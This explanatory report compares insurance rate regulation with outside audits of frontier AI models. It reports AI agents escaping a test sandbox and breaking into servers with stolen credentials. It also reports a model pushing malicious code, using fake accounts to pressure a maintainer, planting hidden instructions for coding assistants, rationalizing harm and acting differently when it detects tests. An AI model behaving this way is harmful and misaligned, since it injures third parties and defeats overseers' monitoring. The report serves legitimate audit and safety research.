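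About four days before the hearing set for June 10, 2019, Consumer Watchdog learned that Farmers had reached a provisional settlement with its customers. The company agreed to pay $15 million, and a judge gave final approval in August 2020, according to *Insurance Price Optimization Litigation* by Mehri & Skalet, one of the firms that represented the customers. All the parties agreed to ask for the state's inquiry to be dismissed. Consumer Watchdog requested about $1.2 million for its work. Rosenfield was seeking that payment when he described his group's importance, so his account of it deserves some skepticism. The bill still gives an idea of what it costs to prove a past violation, though it covers only one of the three parties on the same side.

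Individual customers got little from the long route. ClaimDepot's *Allstate California $25,000,000 Auto Rating Settlement* estimated the payment at $12.40 per class member.

A serious weakness of approval before use is that a regulator who misses a problem may make it harder to challenge later. Some states approved Allstate's plans without knowing what was in them. Refusing a plan also has limited effect, because the old prices stay in place until the insurer files something better, and the insurer can propose the same method in another state.

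Enforcement after the fact can be faster if the rule doesn't depend on intent, as with Direct Line's refunds in Britain. It can also be faster if the insurer has to justify the practice, as with the use of education and occupation in pricing in New York.

### No known penalty for either harm

As of December 2026, no US insurance regulator is known to have formally found that an insurer broke the law by charging customers prices set through price optimization or algorithmic proxy discrimination, or to have fined an insurer for either. Regulators in Maryland, Georgia and a few other states did formally object to plans Allstate had proposed. The money customers received came from private lawsuits. The largest known sum is from Texas, where Farmers customers said the company had charged them more than new customers for virtually the same coverage. Their lawyers valued the 2019 settlement at $52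 million (Lieff Cabraser's *Farmers Auto Insurance Rate Discrimination*).

No case is known, but the public records are too incomplete to rule one out. California Department of Insurance's *Orders of the Commissioner re Rating and Underwriting Practices* lists dozens of orders since 2023. None of the titles mentions either practice, but most give only a company's name and a case number. Connecticut Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Examination Archive* records that the state fined Allstate and Esurance after an examination in December 2022, but its index doesn't give the reason. By contrast, the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation (2026) fined 42 insurers in the first quarter of 2026 and published the violation behind each fine. A regulator may also have confidentially persuaded an insurer to change its prices, which would leave no public order.

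Regulators do punish other pricing violations, usually ones they can establish by checking a premium against a filed plan or a specific ban:

- In 2026 the Texas Department of Insurance ordered GEICO to recalculate premiums it had based on the wrong vehicle codes and repay any overcharge. In another Texas case, GEICO itself reported that it had charged customers for claims on which it had paid nothing, which state law forbids.
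- A routine California examination of Mercury found more than 350,000 violations arising from more than 50 rating and underwriting practices. Mercury settled in 2015 for $1 million (Insurance Journal), or about $3 per violation.

GEICO's 2015 settlement with California came closer to proxy discrimination. After the Consumer Federation of California tested the company's website, the state's insurance department said that GEICO had quoted some customers $100,000 of injury coverage per person as the lowest amount available. The Los Angeles Times' *Geico agrees to $6-million settlement in discriminatory pricing case* (2015) reported that GEICO considered these customers less desirable. The company had to stop using education and occupation to choose which coverage limits to quote, offer certain customers a $15,000 policy, and have its website audited twice a year for three years (Insurance Journal).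 The department was concerned that high quotes would drive people away, and it didn't have to decide whether education was a proxy for race.

Other recent cases involve discrimination or AI but not pricing models. In 2025 Maryland ordered Erie to pay $400,000, though the state could waive half, after four Baltimore insurance agencies accused the company of discriminating against low-income and minority communities (Insurance Journal's *Maryland Regulator Takes Action Against Erie Insurance Over Discrimination Claims* (2025)). Pennsylvania's attorney general settled with GEICO in May 2026 over an AI tool that flagged a new customer for review. GEICO then canceled the customer's policy, allegedly without adequate notice (Clark Hill's *Pennsylvania AG Settles with GEICO over Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The best-known claim about algorithmic proxies, a private lawsuit filed against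 State Farm in 2022, concerns how the company handled homeowners' claims (Insurance Insider's *Will State Farm’s AI discrimination suit break the regulatory dam?*).

### Compliance or undetected violations

Neither Colorado nor Washington, DC, has a proxy discrimination test in force that an insurer could fail, so the lack of penalties provides almost no evidence about insurers' behavior.

Insurers may have obeyed the bans on price optimization. Insurance Journal reported that Colorado's 2015 bulletin gave any insurer using the technique 90 days to submit a new filing, and some may have quietly done so. Others may never have used it. Paula Pallozzi, a Rhode Island official, said that year that her state's warning was preemptive and that there was no evidence insurers were using the technique (Insurance Journal's *States Probing Insurers’ Use of Price Optimization in Rating* (2015)).

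The other possibility is that regulators missed it. Washington State's commissioner, Mike Kreidler, said in 2015 that loyalty penalties were "hard to root out", even though his actuaries were watching for them (Consumer Federation of America, 2015). J. Robert Hunter accused insurers of playing a "shell game" by relabeling rating factors and not filing them, but outsiders would find that hard to check.

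A record with no violations is stronger evidence of compliance when examinations are more likely to detect violations. Suppose regulators examine 20 insurers, 10 of which use price optimization. If each examination has a 10% chance of detecting it, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that regulators will find nothing. If the chance is 80%, they will almost certainly find something.

Allstate's plans give a rough indication of how well regulators detect retention models. Several states objected to the models, but officials in Nevada and West Virginia were apparently unaware of them. Neither state was an early adopter of a ban, so they may have had little reason to look. But Allstate disclosed its models to regulators, and a company that hid them would be harder to catch. A third explanation for the thin record is that some regulators saw such models and allowed them, as Missouri's may have done.

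To get better evidence, regulators could first check the filings insurers made just after the bans. If insurers complied, some should have removed demand models or moved their selected factors closer to the indicated ones. A regulator could then order insurers to supply customer records and use them to build its own retention model. Among customers with the same expected claims and expenses, those most likely to stay shouldn't be paying more. If they are, the regulator would still have to rule out an ordinary cap or an error in the cost estimates, but it would know which insurers to question. To measure detection directly, the regulator could give examiners a mix of old filings, some known to contain retention models, and count how many of those they identify.

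Regulators' own experience would be easier to collect. In April 2018 the Consumer Federation of America (2018) wrote to the departments, 20 by its count, that had issued bulletins. It asked whether insurers had changed their rating plans, whether staff had identified or rejected any price optimization, and whether the departments had the resources to find it. No replies appear to be public.

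## How frontier AI models are audited from outside in 2026

An insurance regulator can order a company to hand over its records, but few bodies have that power over a frontier AI developer. The developer therefore usually decides which outsiders examine its models, for how long and with what information.

These examinations can cover three things. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network. A behavioral evaluation measures what the model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave. A compliance review checks whether the developer followed its own safety rules.

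The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers behavior significantly harder to test than capability. One successful break-in proves that a model is capable of it, but good behavior in a hundred tests doesn't prove that the model will behave well in the next situation, especially if it detected that it was being tested.

### Who examines the models and what they can see

AISI tests models with the developers' cooperation. It has tested several of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute looks for dangerous abilities under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off.

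METR, an independent nonprofit, also works by agreement with the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In a separate review, published in October, researchers from METR and Redwood Research had three weeks of deep access to test how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents.

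Anthropic made its own arrangement with METR after four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during tests that should have been isolated from it. METR gets the transcripts for eight weeks, a period the two sides can extend, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR.

The US government relies on cooperation too. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models. PPC Land reported that the draft proposed a 90-day review before release and that, after the industry objected, the signed order cut this to 30 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the framework as a continuation of the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

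An auditor's access matters as much as its independence. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it performs on each input. An auditor may also get information from outside the model, such as documents, training data and interviews with staff. Anyone can inspect the internals of an open-weight model, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models.

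Outsiders occasionally find evidence without the company's permission. In September 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported early signs of rogue AI agents and hacking attempts on urlquery.net, a public service for scanning websites. As with the reporters who collected insurance quotes, the company can't block this work, but the researchers see only the traces that happen to be public.

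### What is required and what is voluntary

No US measure in the table below legally requires a developer to hire an outside auditor.

| Measure | Legal force | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight at six companies |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | Government access to advanced models before release |
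| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Binding | Developers publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 to take effect in January 2027 | Binding once in effect | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |

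Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

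The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The commitment on auditors is much vaguer. None of the five milestones sets a standard for the audit, specifies the auditor's access or requires a public report, and Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. President Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

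California's law has more force but leaves the checking largely to the company. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they can comply by reporting that none did. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

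New York's law gives oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that wrote the circular letter on insurers' algorithms.

The EU code, which sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring an outside examination. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose a "systemic risk". They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it had to show compliance another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines.

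### Replaying an attack by Claude Mythos 5

AISI's investigation of Claude Mythos 5 shows how much a behavioral audit can establish with good access. In July 2026, AISI gave the model a hacking exercise that involved retrieving hidden data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

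In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project run by a stranger. It created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident with different information. On a long task, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They also added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the model was on the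 live public internet and that its task had never mentioned these accounts.

The researchers let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet. Starting from the same summaries, they separately asked the model about the software's maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications, or 225 per model.

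With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was outside the exercise and would do harm. But it kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. This suggests that a mistaken belief didn't cause the attacks, since they should then have stopped once the model's answers changed. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in three of 25 runs.

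The size of this gap between answers and conduct depends partly on what the models are asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, which a human programmer could also have written. In 12%, it treated the year being 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded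 finishing the task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm it.

### How often newer models attacked, and whether they noticed the test

To find out whether other models would do the same, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each several times.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
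| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The low figures offer limited reassurance. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where doing so is easier. Opus 4.8 reached its reasoning limit in 153 of 200 runs and might have gone further in longer tests. A model that attacks in 1% of such situations still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without attacking.

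The newer Anthropic models also seemed to recognize the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, and when the researchers asked, it identified the purpose in 45% of its answers. The newer models did both much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic had made its models safer or the models behaved well because they suspected a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

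A model that thinks its target is fictional may attack when it would have spared a real person, which can bias the result in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which they were, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But models sometimes make such claims in real use too, so AISI advises evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

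Much of this analysis depended on the models' full written reasoning, which customers don't normally see. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could also read the unredacted transcripts. AISI could not independently verify that the written reasoning reflected what drove the models' behavior.

AISI's position was awkward too, because it was investigating an accident in its own test. It also used Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to run the simulated exercises and classify the results. It is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which should help with the first problem and could help with the second.

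### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also learn from staff, who know which records exist and which questions to ask. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

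The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

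Chan's report doesn't identify the information involved, so an outsider can't tell whether the three broke a reasonable rule. A company can have good reason to limit what its staff share, even with an auditor it invited, because the material may include security details or another company's secrets. But the letter also warned that the way people inside and outside the company had talked about the dismissals discouraged open disagreement about safety. If that is true, auditors may learn less from OpenAI's staff, whichever account of the firings is correct.

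Anthropic's agreement with METR reduces this risk by giving staff permission in advance. California's law helps less, because it protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company, but doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

### Proposals for standards and independence

Several groups have tried to define a proper audit. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) focuses on whether companies follow their own rules. It compares options for who should do the review, what information the reviewer should get and how much to publish. It acknowledges that a review could leak secrets, cost money and damage a company's reputation. Such a review also takes the company's rules as given, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

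*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues that auditors should check companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would be useful under the White House accord because a week of black-box testing and a year inside the company could both count as hiring an external auditor.

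The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations that includes METR and Transluce, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation's independence, access and transparency. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard forms that researchers working without a company's invitation can use to report flaws, and legal protection for those who look for flaws in good faith.

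It is harder to agree on who should choose and pay the auditor. An auditor that wants a developer to rehire it has a reason to be lenient. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see anything confidential. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Licensing could keep out unqualified auditors. But if developers could choose among the licensed bodies, those bodies might compete by offering the easiest certification.

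## Which insurance lessons carry over to AI audits

AI auditors can use much of what insurance regulators learned about gathering evidence. The regulators' standards are harder to apply, because they were based on the legal principle that a fair price should reflect expected cost, and there is no equivalent principle for how an AI model should behave.

### The objective behind the model

Louisiana's chief actuary objected more to the purpose of Allstate's retention models than to the facts that went into them. The closest thing to a purpose in an AI model is its training objective, which is whatever the developer's scoring system rewarded during training.

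One experiment suggests how much that information helps. Researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then trained it not to reveal this. They gave the model to four teams that didn't know what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that those three relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. One failed team is weak evidence, but *AuditBench* also cites a study in which auditors who could only send prompts and read answers couldn't identify models that were hiding their abilities.

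AISI, too, knew too little about Claude Mythos 5's training to confirm why the model kept attacking.

This lesson carries over well, except that a trained AI model can pick up goals its developer never intended, whereas a retention model follows its formula. Knowing the objective helps an auditor choose tests, but the auditor still has to run them.

### Between the model and the user

Regulators found price optimization in the gap between the indicated and the selected rate. There is a similar gap between an AI model and the product built on it, because the developer adds instructions, filters and software that decides which model answers each request.

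Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of a certain kind of request, and a filter blocks 95% of those answers. Ordinary users then receive dangerous answers to 0.1% of these requests. If the company exempts some business customers from the filter, those customers receive dangerous answers to 2%, and an auditor who tests only the ordinary product will not detect the higher rate.

The gap can also appear during an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the four assurance levels, reports that providers sometimes swap in a weaker or compressed model without notice when their servers are overloaded. Providers also update models partway through an evaluation, which can invalidate the earlier results. The insurance lesson matters even more here because an insurance customer can at least read the selected rate on the bill, while an AI user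 usually can't tell which version of a model gave an answer.

Auditors should look at more than what customers receive. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment, and no customer was using them.

### Records of what happened

Maryland's regulators could judge Allstate's plan because they had three prices for each of 92,792 policyholders. The equivalent for an AI audit is a log of real conversations and the actions AI agents took.

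OpenAI's own research shows that such records can help predict how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a newer model write a replacement. They used the rate of misbehavior in the replacements to forecast the new model's rate after release. They compared these forecasts with results from OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Among the kinds of misbehavior that both methods covered and whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

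Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers also tried a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for the private data. An outside auditor could therefore make useful but less accurate forecasts without the company's records.

The auditing method carries over to AI, but the power to demand records mostly doesn't. State regulators can rely on existing laws, as the NAIC points out, while METR has to ask for records. Conversations are also more private than premiums, which anyone can compare, and harder to judge. A person or another AI model has to decide whether a conversation contains misbehavior, and either can be wrong.

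### A threshold chosen before the test

Washington, DC, measured a racial gap in premiums without first deciding how large a gap was acceptable, so no insurer could fail. AI evaluations often have the same defect. Brundage and colleagues write that the criteria for passing are often implicit, and that organizations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability.

Fixing the criteria in advance is probably the easiest lesson to adopt. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and froze their forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4, before looking at the results. One hypothesis failed. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as in the previous model. The researchers also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases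 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. If they had chosen their measures afterward, they could have left out both results.

Colorado's draft shows that a test can be precise and still badly designed. AI adds another risk, since a developer who has seen the test could train a model to pass it. An auditor can reduce that risk by publishing the threshold and scoring rules but keeping the test scenarios secret.

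### Declared baselines and signed statements

Under NAIC's guidance, an insurer must explain a rating factor that differs from its indicated value. An AI developer could likewise state, before release, how often it expects each kind of misbehavior, and then explain any large error in those predictions. For calculator hacking, Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product, which is an explanation an auditor could check.

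A company's published safety framework can also serve as a baseline, and California can penalize a large developer that doesn't follow its own. But Brundage and colleagues warn that there is little value in verifying a trivial claim, such as that a company thought about safety before releasing a product. Insurers also calculate their own baseline, the indicated rate, but they have to derive it from insurance claims. So this lesson carries over only where the developer has made a commitment specific enough to violate.

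The case for checking signed statements against data is stronger. Most of the British firms whose attestations the FCA checked lacked adequate records. Brundage and colleagues describe a worse example from aviation, in which Boeing itself came to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. In an internal survey, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests said they felt undue pressure from management. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

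An attestation is still useful because it makes someone answerable. Jon Godfread, an insurance commissioner quoted by the Casualty Actuarial Society, says the final responsibility for a model's decision lies with the company and its board. An auditor should test whether the signed statement is true. If an officer attests that the company monitors all its internal AI agents, the auditor can pick 50 agents at random from the computing records and ask for their monitoring logs. If 10% of the agents are unmonitored, the sample has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them.

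An AI audit that relies on computing records works only if those records are complete. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial audits are poor at catching deliberate fraud. AI audits would have the same trouble with a company that falsified its logs.

### Rules that a new name can't defeat

Earnix replaced the word "elasticity" with "competitive", but Britain's price limit applies whatever a firm calls its method. AI auditors face similar arguments over words. A rule against "scheming" would invite disputes about what the model intended. If the rule bars a model from submitting code to a stranger's project without permission, an auditor can check the logs. Mythos 5 would have broken that rule whether or not it believed its target was a fictional "persona".

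Researchers are already using this approach for models that recognize tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) measures how differently a model behaves in test-like and ordinary situations, setting aside whether it is "aware" of anything.

A rule based on effects applies only after the effect has occurred. This is acceptable for an overcharge, which Direct Line could refund. For irreversible harm, an auditor also has to examine what the model can do and whether the safeguards work.

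### A rating plan doesn't notice the examiner

An insurer often gets weeks of notice before an examination and can tidy its files, but its rating plan gives the same price for the same inputs, whether the driver is real or invented by a researcher.

Unlike pricing algorithms, AI models can give different answers to the same prompt, so one good result proves little. They can also often distinguish a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labeled as tests 98.9% to 100% of those from each type of traditional test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Simple clues, such as exam-style questions, gave away many of the tests.

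A model's written reasoning won't always show that it has noticed it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research in which Anthropic examined Claude's internal activity and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

Whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior seems to depend on the model and the task. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, also cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehavior. The evidence from *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, is more mixed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't, but the researchers saw no systematic influence on outcomes. In one task, the model reasoned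 that the correct response to a simulated test might be to refuse, decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. Recognizing a test can also bias results in the opposite direction, as it may have with GPT-6 Astra, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark from AISI researchers, warns of both biases.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the damage this can do. A model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If the model schemes less often when it recognizes a test, the real rate could be 25%. They also prove that an average score can't reveal such a gap. One model might misbehave in every test-like situation and in no ordinary one, while another misbehaves half the time in both kinds. Over an equal mix of the two, both models score 50%.

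More tests of the same kind won't keep a model from recognizing that it is being tested, but real records can help. In the simulations built from actual ChatGPT conversations, three measures of test recognition were all within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use. Insurance regulators wanted customer records to see what a company had charged. AI auditors can also use records of real conversations to build tests that resemble real use.

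### No expected cost for an answer

An auditor has to judge an AI model's answer against some other baseline. The available ones are laws, the company's safety framework and any written specification of how the model should behave.

Insurers have trouble pricing AI risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI fails three of them outright, because insurers don't know how often losses will occur, how large they could get or how their customers use the technology. In 2026, more than 60 insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies.

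Auditors can recognize some AI misconduct without a subtle baseline. Breaking into another company's servers with stolen credentials, for example, is illegal regardless of the specification. But many questions about AI behavior, such as how far a model should go to finish a task, look more like proxy discrimination, where regulators had plenty of data but couldn't agree on a baseline to compare it with.

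### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Insurers apply a pricing rule to every customer who fits it, so auditors can find the harm in a modest sample. Only 2% of Allstate's Maryland customers faced a large increase, yet a random sample of 3,000 would have included about 60 of them. The gravest AI failures may be far rarer, so a sample of that size could miss them.

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

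(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The auditor can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to estimate how many failures to expect. At a million uses a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
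|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in 1 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when testers see no failures, the usual exact method gives a lower bound of zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that a sample with no failures looks the same whether the true rate is 1 in 10 billion or 10 billion times smaller.

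The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor ran 100 scenarios 30 times each, and every run of a given scenario produced the same result, the 3,000 runs would count as only 100 independent trials. The upper bound would then be about 3%, or nearly 30,000 failures a day. If the model detected the tests and behaved differently during them, the bound might not apply to real use.

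Even very large samples miss some failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one. If the deployed system handled a million conversations a day, users would run into the failure every ten days on average.

Researchers have found ways to estimate the risk of rare failures from a limited number of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolate to predict the highest probability in a larger set of prompts. Their forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gets more information from each trial by steering the model toward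 harmful answers and using statistics designed for rare events.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behavior in stages. For example, they might keep the worst tenth of a model's answers, generate prompts similar to the ones that produced them, and repeat. After four stages, they would reach behavior with a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. So far they have tried this on answers that are far too long or repetitive, which are wasteful but not catastrophic. The probabilities apply only to the artificial set of prompts they define, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

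Red teaming, in which testers look only for the worst answers, can find severe failures but doesn't show how often users will encounter them.

### Published arguments for and against

Few writers seem to have compared insurance rate regulation with AI audits directly. The closest argument draws on bank supervision. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, proposes a law that would bar companies from training models above a certain size unless they submit to government supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and delay a release. They could start with informal guidance and step in more forcefully as they learned about the risks. Wills concedes that supervisors might use their discretion arbitrarily, attract hackers because of the secrets they hold, or defer too much to companies that pay much higher salaries.

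Insurance provides evidence for and against this proposal. Maryland got its customer records by using its discretion to ask follow-up questions. But discretion also let New Mexico approve Allstate's plan without reviewing it, and similar plans had very different outcomes in different states.

US bank regulators have been cautious about applying their methods to the newest AI. In April 2026 three agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of banks' models. The bulletin announcing the change, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so the exclusion may be temporary. Still, after 15 years of experience with the old guidance, they didn't think they could simply extend it to these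 systems.

A separate debate is whether insurance companies, rather than their regulators, could make AI safer. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who all have ties to a company that insures AI, argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers can reward careful AI companies and punish reckless ones, as early fire insurers did with buildings. Trout's more guarded academic paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), finds that insurance reduces harm only under certain conditions. He favors requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer they own jointly.

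*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses two decades of cyber insurance to argue that insurance is limited as a way to make AI safer. Cyber insurers lacked data on attacks, and their long questionnaires often missed how customers had set up their defenses. The insurers didn't know which precautions worked best, and competition discouraged them from asking harder questions. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as difficult for insurers, and they prefer laws that require companies to report risks and incidents.

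Their argument is mainly about insurers' incentives, so it isn't a direct argument against copying insurance regulators. But their criticism of questionnaires applies to the NAIC's new AI questionnaire and to any AI audit that relies on similar forms. They prefer a remedy close to a data call.

### Why insurance may be a poor model

The best argument against the comparison is that insurance regulators had an easier job and still struggled. They could compel evidence, read fixed rate tables and compare prices with costs, and the harms they looked for affected thousands of people at a time. Even so, no US regulator is known to have penalized an insurer for either harm. An AI auditor with less power and a less predictable system to audit should expect to do worse.

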